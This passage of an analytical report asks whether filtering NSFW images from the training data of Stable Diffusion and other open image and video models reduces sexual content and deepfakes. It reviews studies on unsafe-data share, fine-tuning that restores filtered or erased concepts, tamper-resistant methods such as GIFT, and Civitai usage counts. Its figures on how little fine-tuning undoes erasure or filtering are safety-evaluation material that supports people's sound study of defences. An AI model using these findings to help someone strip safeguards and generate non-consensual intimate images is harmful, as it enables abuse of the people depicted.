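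The study compares different people in one model, not different amounts of data for the same person. The team estimates that training new models to find the threshold directly would cost about $10 million for a subject with 100,000 images. Nudity is also a much broader subject than one face, so these figures don't show how many explicit images a filter can safely miss.

### Varying the share of unsafe images

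One study, *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), measured how a model's output changes with the amount of unsafe material in its training data. It trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly on about 8 million images, mostly AI-generated, changing only the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. "Unsafe" covers nine categories, including violence and weapons as well as nudity and sexual content. Each trained model received 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts chosen to draw out unsafe pictures. The table shows the percentage of generated images that the classifier flagged. The last two columns count only images flagged for the category named, across all 10,000 prompts.

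| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | Nudity | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

A later model trained with 0.6% unsafe images scored 18.4% for unsafe output on a sample of the prompts, between the results for 0% and 1.2%. More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but the increase slowed quickly as their share rose.

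Nudity in the generated images levels off sooner than the overall unsafe rate. Nude images made up 27.9% of the unsafe images in the 1.2% collection, or about 0.34% of all its images, and that share produced more than three-quarters of the total rise in nudity. To reach 5% and 9.6%, the team added duplicates in equal numbers from all nine categories, which raised nudity to roughly 0.75% and 1.25% of the training images. Going from 0.75% to 1.25% made no measurable difference. New images might have had more effect, since duplicates add no variety.

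If Stable Diffusion behaves similarly, a filter has to remove nearly all sexual images before the model changes much. LAION's published statistics imply that up to 1.9% of LAION-5B has a punsafe score between 0.45 and 0.95. If a fifth of those images were sexual, a threshold of 0.98 would keep sexual images amounting to almost 0.4% of the index. A model trained from scratch at that threshold might then generate nearly as much nudity as an unfiltered one. Version 2.1 was trained only briefly at 0.98, which could be why it showed no more nudity than 2.0 in the prompt tests.

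Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the number of unsafe images matters or only their share. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into collections of 8 million and 1 million. The model trained on the larger collection produced 20.6% unsafe images, and the model trained on the smaller one produced 26.2%. When they kept the share at 1.2% and reduced the collection from 8 million to 1 million, the rate rose only to 21.5%. The share therefore matters more, at least for a fixed amount of training. This is consistent with the thresholds for faces and art styles, because within a single dataset a higher count is also a higher share.

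The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The team repeated the training with five random starting points and generated five sets of images from each model. The models' average rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% when trained without unsafe images, and from 21.6% to 22.0% when unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training data. The ranges don't overlap, which is good evidence that the difference is real. But in the published grid of results, the first row and the first column are identical for both shares. This looks like a copying error, so the exact figures need checking.

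The share of unsafe images in the training data made no visible difference on harmless prompts. Version 2.0 did produce far less nudity than 1.4 in the test that combined a nationality with the word "body", probably because those prompts were ambiguous. Clearly harmless prompts produce unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so a filter can improve little.

Even the model trained on no unsafe images produced them for 18.3% of adversarial prompts. Unsafe training images that the filter missed explain only part of this. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Training on real web photographs that had passed the original filter raised the rate to 23.1%, which is a concern for models like Stable Diffusion that learn from such photographs. A text encoder designed to avoid unsafe content reduced it to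 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model composes unsafe pictures from safe parts. This explanation is more plausible for violent scenes than for anatomy absent from the training data, and only 2.7% of the generated images were flagged for nudity.

### What filtering costs in quality

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they had removed only 1.2% of the images. Rajan and colleagues removed about 38% of CC12M, a set of some 12 million web images, and found a clear loss. They chose 11 categories to restrict, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children, as well as five harmless ones. When asked for restricted content, the model trained on the full set produced it 56.4% of the time and the filtered model 5.9%. The filtered model scored 79.3 on a test of how well pictures follow harmless prompts, compared with 84.2 for the unfiltered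 model.

The strict filter for version 2.0 probably removed much less than 38% of the images. But it removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people, so it could have made the model worse at generating people while leaving average image quality almost unchanged.

Rajan and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of the loss. An image of a rifle on sand also contains useful information about light, shadow and sand. They split the caption of each such image in two, so that one part of the network learns from "an assault rifle" and another from "a dark object resting on sand". After training, the developer deletes the part that learned about rifles and could release the weights without it. On CC12M this recovered more than half of the lost score, bringing it to 82.3, but the model produced restricted content 13.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the model trained only on safe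 images. The experiments don't test how easily someone could teach the released model the same content again.

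## Experiments that fine-tune a filtered model

How much fine-tuning a model needs to produce a subject its developer kept out depends on whether it has already learned that subject. A model that never learned it has to learn it from new images, while one that learned it before the developer suppressed it may need only a little fine-tuning to undo the suppression. One way to tell the two apart is to fine-tune the model on harmless images that don't show the subject. If the model then produces the subject, it had retained it from earlier training.

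Stable Diffusion 2.0 falls somewhere in between. Its training data included some sexual images that LAION's classifier had missed and many images of clothed people, and its text encoder already represented sexual words. No published study seems to have measured how much fine-tuning 2.0 would need to draw nudity well, so any estimate has to come from related cases.

### What it cost to turn 2.0 into 2.1

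Stability AI's own fine-tuning is one such case. It took 220,000 steps at the looser threshold for the 512-pixel model and 155,000 for the 768-pixel model. Step counts understate its share of the total cost, because 2.0 spent many of its early steps on small images. If the cost of a step is proportional to the number of pixels, a step at 512 pixels costs as much as four at 256. The original training of the 512-pixel model then comes to

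$$\frac{550{,}000}{4} + 850{,}000 = 987{,}500$$

full-size steps, and the additional training was 22% of that. For the 768-pixel model, the same calculation gives 21% for the steps at 0.98 and 29% for all the additional training.

If the doubtful figure of 200,000 GPU-hours in Stability AI's model cards is roughly right for 2.0, each 2.1 model took around 40,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. That is much less computing than training from scratch, but far more than a hobbyist could do at home.

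Stability AI said that version 2.1 regained the ability to draw ordinary people, along with various art styles and pop culture. Nudity did not clearly return, since the usual prompt test flagged no more images from 2.1 than from 2.0. But the company was not trying to restore nudity, and most of the images in the late steps would probably have passed the old filter. Someone who wanted sexual images would train almost entirely on them. Version 2.1 is therefore better evidence of how much training it takes to repair a broad ability than of how much a misuser would need.

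### Putting people back into GLIDE (filtered)

In 2022, LAION used LAION-5B to fine-tune GLIDE (filtered), which OpenAI had trained without pictures of people, and restored its ability to generate them. This ability was similarly broad, but restoring it took less equipment.

LAION started training on a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which could process only one image at a time. It then moved to eight data-centre processors provided by Stability AI and trained on about 25 million captioned images. The resulting model often drew watermarks, so LAION trained it on about a million more images, some from curated collections such as COCO, and the watermarks became less frequent. LAION did not change OpenAI's separate program for enlarging the pictures.

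LAION published sample pictures to show the change, but no success rate or training time. The 25 million new images amounted to more than a third of the number OpenAI had used to train the model, 67 million. LAION did not report how the model performed during fine-tuning, so a much smaller number might have been enough.

LAION also dropped new images tagged as NSFW or probably NSFW, and it removed captions that contained certain slurs. Fine-tuning can therefore restore images of people while leaving out most sexual images, which is what Stability AI said it wanted from 2.1. Because of this filtering, LAION's project, like Stability AI's, did not test how easily a filtered model learns sexual content.

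### How little data a narrow subject needs

Creţu and colleagues measured relearning directly in the models they had trained with and without images of children. The target was again a child wearing glasses. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one to produce the target, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more.

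After fine-tuning, the children drawn by the filtered models still looked about three years older than those drawn by the unfiltered ones, down from a gap of seven to eight years. When the team instead fine-tuned the models to draw one particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

These filtered models had already partly learned to depict children before fine-tuning, because the filter had left thousands of images of children in their training data. The cartoon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a better test of whether fine-tuning can teach a model something new. The team fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 generated images then showed the character wearing glasses.

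The character's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The model still learned the character, but it could not reliably combine the character with glasses until the team also trained the text encoder, after which it succeeded 85 times out of 100. Version 2.0 would probably not have this difficulty with nudity, because its encoder already represents the relevant words.

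| Model | What it lacked | New images | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 512 pixels | Many pictures of people, and most sexual images | About 450 million, counting repeats | About 22% of the original training | Better people, by the company's account |
| GLIDE (filtered), by LAION | Pictures of people | About 26 million | Eight data-centre processors, time not reported | People in sample pictures |
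| Filtered models of Creţu and colleagues | Most images of children | 1,000 | 16 minutes on one processor | Target as easy to produce as without the filter, or nearly so |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, new character | Every image of the character | 200 | Not reported | 87 of 100 images correct |

The amounts of data in the table vary widely, partly because the experiments had different goals. A cartoon character looks much the same in every picture, while people differ in age, build, clothing and pose. Stability AI and LAION also had no reason to use as few images as possible. Nudity is a much broader subject than one character, but 2.0 can already draw people, so the amount of data it needs to learn nudity is probably closer to the bottom of the table. A few hundred pictures might teach it little beyond one kind of nude.

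### Harmless fine-tuning after concept erasure

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (*Unstable Unlearning*, 2024) tested whether erased content stays erased when someone fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the resulting models on other material from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of different celebrities.

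The table gives their results for version 1.4, as the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased celebrity or found unsafe content:

| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before fine-tuning | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
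| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

The new pictures did not include the erased celebrities, so the model must have kept their faces through the erasure. ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues had used to greatly reduce nudity in version 1.4, lost nearly all its effect on celebrities.

The figures for unsafe content cover self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, but not sexual images. UCE looks stable on these figures mainly because it had erased so little. Before any fine-tuning, 65% of the pictures were still unsafe. Its result for celebrities is more impressive. UCE rewrites the part of the network that connects words with image content, so that a celebrity's name leads to a general idea such as "a person". This works well for a concept tied to a particular name, but nudity has no single name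 and can appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

A small amount of fine-tuning can restore erased content. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought some of them back. With ESD, more of the erased content returned when the developer had erased more concepts at once. In another test, MACE had erased cars but not aeroplanes, and after fine-tuning the model generated a car when asked for an aeroplane. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own products, even on harmless images, could therefore restore unwanted content without noticing.

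Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified diffusion model in which a single matrix estimates the noise. They assume that erasure was complete, so the matrix has no effect in the directions $C$ that represent the erased concept. Fine-tuning then produces a correction in those directions of at least

$$\|P_C \nabla L_t\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is the size of the correction that falls within $C$. The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 when the image is mostly noise, and $\gamma$ measures how much the fine-tuning overlaps with the erased concept. If $\gamma$ is positive, some change is unavoidable.

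The proof's bound shows that fine-tuning changes the weights in those directions, but it cannot explain how a particular face returns when the new images don't include it. A matrix with nothing left in those directions would also describe a model that had never learned the concept. The experiments are better evidence of how the face returns.

A model can pass a test that uses only prompts and still relearn the removed content after a few minutes of fine-tuning. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness with toxic prompts. It compares methods for removing nudity, violence and horror, and includes Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example of "dataset cleaning".

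### Methods designed to resist relearning

Some newer methods try to make the unwanted content hard to learn again. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training. One uses ordinary images and the normal training loss, so that the model continues to draw them well. The other uses unwanted images and minimises a different loss:

$$L_{\text{immunize}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2\,\right] + \beta\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

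The first term is the usual squared error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at estimating the noise in unwanted images. The second term, $L_{\text{noise}}$, pushes the network's internal response to those images towards random noise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This is meant to destroy information that could remain inside the network even when the finished pictures look clean.

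The researchers tested GIFT on version 1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data. A model edited with ESD relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 steps of fine-tuning. With GIFT, the model produced only noise until about step 600. It then began to copy the training pictures, but it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. IMMA, an older method, blocked the style throughout fine-tuning, but it also damaged the model's pictures of unrelated subjects.

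For sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues report that the ESD model quickly went back to producing explicit images, while the GIFT model still produced noisy or failed images after 2,500 steps, the last point tested. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps", but the protection may hold for much longer or fail soon afterwards.

For sexual content, the team shows sample pictures but reports no success rates. It used only 40 pornographic images, divided between the defence and the attack, so the simulated attacker had very little to learn from. A real attacker could easily collect thousands of varied pictures. The method handles one concept at a time and needs representative examples of what it should block, which the team concedes may be hard to assemble.

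When Abdalla and colleagues trained the protected model for 1,000 further steps on a harmless landscape prompt, its resistance to sexual content increased. By contrast, Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning weakened the protection from older methods. Abdalla and colleagues leave the reason for the increase to future work. They also did not test GIFT on a filtered model, where it would have less to suppress.

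### A filtered language model

The strongest evidence that the effects of filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without documents on "dual-use" biology, knowledge that could help both medicine and weapons development. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the training documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed topics.

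The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text like that removed by the filter. The filtered models resisted relearning over all 10,000 steps, while earlier methods that suppress knowledge after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Next, the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics did not change. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. So circuit breaking had left recoverable information about those topics in the model, while filtering apparently had not. This difference probably carries over to image models, since models trained to erase celebrities generate them again after harmless fine-tuning. But no published study seems to have made this comparison between filtering and erasure on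 the same image model.

The amount of resistance is less likely to carry over. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the models, and the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The researchers expect the data to be the main obstacle, because specialists have to produce it. The creators of the biology dataset and its tests reported spending over $200,000 on them.

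Sexual images are plentiful online and don't require specialists. The standard for success is also lower because a picture only has to look convincing, while an answer about biology has to be correct. The main obstacle protecting the filtered language model is therefore almost absent for sexual images.

The kind of content also matters. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other language-model projects in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many sources. This could reconcile their result with Schramowski and colleagues' view that a model should learn what offensive content looks like.

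Nudity doesn't fit clearly into either group. It resembles factual knowledge in that a model needs training images that show anatomical detail to draw it accurately. But images of nudity are common and varied, and they overlap with pictures of swimmers, statues and clothed people. A filtered image model would probably relearn nudity more easily than these language models relearned the filtered material, though perhaps less easily than a model whose developer had only suppressed the content.

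Filtering also failed to stop the language models from using dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence worked when the team combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Image tools that accept pictures as input may have a similar weakness, but none of these experiments tested for it.

### Who bears the cost of relearning

Kamachee and colleagues claim that filtering is a substantial barrier to misuse, citing O'Brien and colleagues and the GLIDE paper. Neither source measured how much fine-tuning a filtered image model needs before it can generate sexual content, so the size of the barrier remains uncertain.

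Creţu and colleagues offer a way to think about it. The time a person needs to get an unwanted image is

$$T = t_1 + t_2\,Q$$

where $t_1$ is the time to modify the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ the number of attempts. They argue that an open model is secure only if $t_1$ is comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch. They put the original training of Stable Diffusion 1 at tens of thousands of processor hours. Their own fine-tuning took 16 minutes, so by this standard the filter offered no protection.

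This is the right standard for judging whether a filter can stop a determined person with some technical skill. A filter can't, and even a much better one would probably delay such a person by only days. Filtering is a much greater obstacle for people who have never trained a model. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make fake intimate images are teenagers with few technical skills. They also compare filtering to anti-piracy measures, citing research that found legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. This shows that small obstacles can change what casual users do, but it doesn't show how many of them a filtered image model would deter.

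If people share a modified model, only one person has to do the modification. For everyone who downloads the result, $t_1$ shrinks to the time it takes to find and install a file. If a thousand people use a model that took 16 minutes to modify, the average modification time is about one second per user. If a better defence raised the modification time to 1,000 hours and 10,000 people used the result, the average would still be only six minutes. A more resistant model mainly reduces the chance that anyone makes the first modified copy, and does little to slow down later users.

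Websites that host modified models can make them harder to find, but not reliably. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users archived more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

How long a filter delays misuse therefore depends on whether someone with the necessary skill wants to fine-tune the model and share the result. People had less reason to do this for Stable Diffusion 2, because version 1 could already generate nudity and remained free to download.

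## What people used each version for

Few people adapted Stable Diffusion 2, for sexual images or for anything else. The main evidence comes from Civitai, where users share modified image models and the pictures they make with them. Most of these models are adapters, small files of extra weights that work only with a base model. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models and images for each version of Stable Diffusion, and they cite the result as evidence that filtering works. Their figures show that people used version 2 less for sexual content, but mostly because they used it less for everything.

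### Models and images on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues used the site's filters to count the models built on each version. They also added up the hits from image searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". Their ratio is the number of NSFW models divided by the number of SFW ("safe for work") models, so 0.49 means 49 NSFW models for every 100 SFW models. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

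| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of NSFW to SFW models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Implied number of SFW models | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| Implied NSFW share of all models | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| Hits in the image searches | over 179,345 | 128 | over 300,000 |

Version 2 has 199 times fewer NSFW models than version 1. But it also has about 81 times fewer SFW models, and no NSFW filter was meant to cause that. The drop in NSFW models is the product of a general loss of interest and a shift away from sexual content:

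$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx \frac{75{,}700}{930}\times\frac{0.49}{0.20} \approx 81.4 \times 2.45$$

If people had lost interest in every kind of content equally, there would have been about 460 NSFW models for version 2 alongside the 930 SFW ones, but there were only 186. This roughly 2.5-fold difference is too large to be chance if people uploaded the models independently, but it is far smaller than 199-fold.

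The gap in the image searches is even larger, a factor of 1,401, but it can't be corrected in the same way because Kamachee and colleagues give no matching count of harmless images. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. The search for "nsfw" images from version 1 reached that limit, and all three SDXL searches appear to have reached it too, judging by their total. The true totals for version 1 and SDXL could be much higher.

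Part of the remaining 2.45-fold difference may reflect when people uploaded their models. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed data on more than 40 million images posted to Civitai. The share that the site rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The ratio of NSFW to SFW images therefore rose from about 0.7 to 4, a larger change than the gap between any two versions in the table. If people uploaded most version 2 models early, before sexual content became so common there, those models would have a low ratio even without a filter. SDXL's later release would likewise raise its ratio. Counting models by upload date would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for timing.

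A few prolific users could also have shifted the total for version 2, which was only 186 NSFW models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that one Civitai user had uploaded 975 models of celebrities.

Civitai also defines NSFW broadly. Its image ratings put partial nudity and graphic violence in the same category, R, which researchers usually count as NSFW. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) compared these ratings with OpenAI's automatic moderation on requests that users posted to the site. The ratings marked 43% of the requests as NSFW, while OpenAI's system flagged 31% of the requests with images, and the two agreed about 77% of the time. A broad definition probably raises the ratio for every version, so it matters less for comparing versions than for judging how much of the content is pornographic.

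### Why the count cannot separate the two thresholds

Kamachee and colleagues' count combines Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, although they present it under a heading about 2.0. Their search terms also cover both versions. Brack and colleagues tested the two separately and noted that 2.1 had a "much more lenient" filter.

Most of the version 2 models on Civitai were probably built on 2.1. The site launched in November 2022, the same month as 2.0. Two weeks after releasing 2.0, Stability AI replaced it with 2.1, which it said made better pictures of people. Anyone who started an adapter after that had little reason to choose 2.0. If most of the models were built on 2.1, the low NSFW ratio applies mostly to a model that finished training at the loose threshold of 0.98.

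The strict filter may still have had an effect, since 2.1 may have learned too little about nudity in its short additional training to attract people who wanted sexual images. But the count would be the same if those people had avoided 2.1 for some other reason.

Separate counts for 2.0 and 2.1 would be more informative, because the two versions share a text encoder. A clearly higher NSFW ratio among models built on 2.1 would suggest that the threshold mattered, although 2.1 also had more training. There are only about 1,100 version 2 models, so there may be too few built on 2.0 for a reliable comparison.

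### Why people abandoned version 2

Other sources confirm that people lost interest in version 2 in general. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were 1.5 and the SDXL base model, together downloaded about 5 million times a month. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found that, among adapters of the most common type on Civitai, 31% were based on version 1.5 and 25% on SDXL variants. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) also found that 1.5 was the most common base.

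Some users blamed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post saying that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate NSFW content. Another post they quote complains about the loss of celebrities and artists as well as NSFW content, but Mostaque attributed the loss of celebrities and artists to the new text encoder. A few selected posts can't show how common either complaint was.

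The text encoder is hard to rule out as a cause of these differences in popularity because it changed at the same points as the filter. *SDXL*, Stability AI's technical report on that model (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), lists the encoders for each version. SDXL brought back OpenAI's encoder, which version 2 had dropped, and added a larger OpenCLIP encoder. People adopted version 1 and SDXL, which both use OpenAI's encoder, and abandoned version 2, which does not. With only three model families to compare, popularity fits the choice of encoder at least as well as it fits the filtering.

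The new encoder also made existing add-ons incompatible. Version 1's encoder represents each piece of a prompt as 768 numbers and version 2's as 1,024, so an adapter that works on those numbers can't simply be moved from one version to the other. Version 1 had been out for three months, and people had already begun to build tools for it. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, came out in September 2022.

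By January 2025 version 1.5 had a large collection of add-ons. Of the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic list, at least 22 were for 1.5 and at least five were for SDXL or a popular model for cartoon characters. That leaves at most three for anything else, including version 2. Several of the adapters for 1.5 are aids for any kind of picture, such as ones that add detail or correct badly drawn hands. Someone who made only landscapes or portraits therefore also had a reason to stay with 1.5. (Most of these tools appeared after version 2, so they may be a result of 1.5's popularity more than its original cause.)

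SDXL was incompatible with the old add-ons too, yet many people switched to it. The likely reason is that its pictures were much better. In a study by Podell and colleagues, people chose their favourite from four pictures, each by a different model:

| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| SDXL with an extra refining step | 48.44% |
| SDXL base model | 36.93% |
| Version 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Version 2.1 | 6.71% |

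Stability AI ran the study itself, and asking people to choose among four pictures is a weak way to compare the two they rarely picked. Still, the results give no evidence that 2.1 was better than 1.5. The two models' U-Nets are almost the same size, with 865 million parameters in 2.1 and 860 million in 1.5, while SDXL's has 2.6 billion. Users who moved from 1.5 to 2.1 had to give up familiar tools and prompts for little visible improvement.

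Version 2 also got a bad reputation within days. The Decoder reported that a community devoted to sexual images planned to raise money for unrestricted models of its own. By the time 2.1 arrived with a looser filter, many people most interested in such images had already decided against version 2. A few months later, Brack and colleagues tested three popular modified models, at least two of which were based on version 1.

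Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models set users' expectations and shape what people build later. That is plausible, but it means version 2 could have failed because version 1 came first and was already good enough, rather than because of the filter.

The filter may still have contributed to the general loss of interest, because 2.0's trouble depicting people would have put off users making ordinary portraits. People who want sexual images also make up a large part of Civitai's community, and some of the tools they build are useful to everyone. If they avoided version 2, other users had fewer tools. The filter may therefore account for part of the factor of 81, and other causes may account for part of the factor of 2.45.

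### The conflicting evidence on SDXL

SDXL has the highest ratio of NSFW to SFW models in the Civitai count, but its base model produced the fewest unsafe images in Wu and colleagues' prompt tests. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images for SDXL, while Wu and colleagues speculate that it filtered them out, as it had for version 2.

Stability AI has not said which is right. Podell and colleagues describe the training images only as an "internal dataset". They report the images' dimensions in detail because part of their method depends on them, but they don't describe an NSFW filter.

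Neither inference is strong. The classifier Wu and colleagues used misses so many unsafe images that a model could score well on their test even if its training data included a fair amount of nudity.

A high share of sexual adapters is also weaker evidence of sexual training data than it seems, because people make adapters mainly for things the base model does badly. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 requests in which Civitai users offered payment for models or images between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for tools that steer a model towards content it was not trained to generate, and requests for NSFW content grew to a majority. If SDXL's base model were already good at sexual images, users would want fewer adapters for them. A filtered base model could therefore have a higher NSFW ratio than an unfiltered one, if enough people want to use it.

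This explanation can only be partial, because version 1 was trained on unfiltered data and a third of the models based on it are still NSFW. Some adapters add a particular style, pose or person rather than the general ability to draw nudity. Even so, the explanation means that the ratio is a poor guide to what a developer left in the training data.

Both teams' measurements may also be right, because modified models often behave very differently from their base models. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) found that models from Hugging Face generated fewer harmful images than models from Civitai. About 55% of the images from the safest model were safe, compared with 18% for the least safe. Wagner and Cetinic gave ten of Civitai's most popular models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly drew the women nude and often drew the men in professional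 clothes. The base versions of 1.5 and SDXL showed a similar but weaker bias.

What version 2 shows about filtering depends on whether Stability AI also filtered SDXL's training data. If Wu and colleagues are right, it did, and users abandoned version 2 but adapted SDXL for sexual images on a large scale. The difference would be that users found SDXL worth the effort. If Kamachee and colleagues are right, people made the most sexual content with the two model families trained on sexual images, including SDXL, as one would expect if filtering works. But the encoder would explain this pattern equally well, and a prompt test would have failed to reveal what SDXL had learned.

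### Models that imitate real people

Kamachee and colleagues use NSFW content as a proxy for abuse. They assume that a model popular for sexual images in general is also popular for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), though they acknowledge that some NSFW content is cartoons. Studies of models made to imitate real people partly test this assumption.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people they imitate are hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The team then examined 15,349 of the more widely used models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024:

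| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of real people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Models with a sexual purpose stated in the name | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |

Of the models that imitate real people, 96% imitate women. Judged by name, Flux models are about four times as likely as Stable Diffusion models to imitate a real person, but only slightly more likely to have a sexual purpose. Names are an unreliable guide, since Civitai bans sexual images of real people and uploaders have a reason to hide what a model is for. The share of models counted as sexual also depends heavily on the counting method. Judged by name, about 4% of the Stable Diffusion models are sexual, while the Civitai count by Kamachee and colleagues implies that 33% of version 1 models are NSFW.

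Hawkins and colleagues attribute Flux's popularity for this purpose to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. An NSFW filter has little effect on either. To make intimate images of a particular person, a model must be able to draw both nudity and that person. The filter limits only its ability to draw nudity, and an adapter trained on ordinary photographs can add the person's likeness.

Hawkins and colleagues grouped all versions of Stable Diffusion together, so their results don't show how version 2 compares with other versions. They also covered only public models and generated no images themselves, so they could not measure how many intimate images people made.

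In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a section of the forum 4chan where people request and share non-consensual intimate imagery. They identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, and used a commercial detection service to guess which model had made each one. Of the images generated entirely by AI, the service attributed 42.4% to SDXL or another version of Stable Diffusion and 15.3% to Flux. The researchers left out photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because the service often mistakes these for real photographs.

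The modified models that people shared in these discussions show a similar pattern, with 35.9% based on SDXL and 29.5% on Flux. More than three years after its release, version 2 does not stand out in any of these figures, though Cui and colleagues did not count it separately from version 1.

About 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute this difference to the many SDXL adapters made for particular celebrities. Users can start from a single photograph of someone who isn't famous, so it makes no difference to these victims whether a base model can already generate famous faces, which is one of the things that changed between versions 1 and 2.

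### Open video models

Use of open video models is similarly concentrated. In the material that Cui and colleagues collected, the detection service attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reported filtering its training data. The next most common model accounted for 7.3%.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten open video models by counting search results on Civitai, an archive of Civitai models and six Reddit forums. For each model, they divided its share of the NSFW results by its share of the SFW results. Wan had 62% of the NSFW model results on Civitai and the archive and 41% of the SFW ones, which gives 1.50. A figure above 1 means that a model is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. They also checked whether each developer's technical report mentions any curation of the training data. Nine of the models have figures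 for both places:

| Model | Report mentions data curation | Civitai and archive | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | No | 2.33 | 0.04 |
| Wan 2.x | Yes | 1.50 | 2.54 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No | 0.89 | 1.90 |
| CogVideoX | Yes | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Cosmos | Yes | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SeedVR2 | No | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Mochi 1 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

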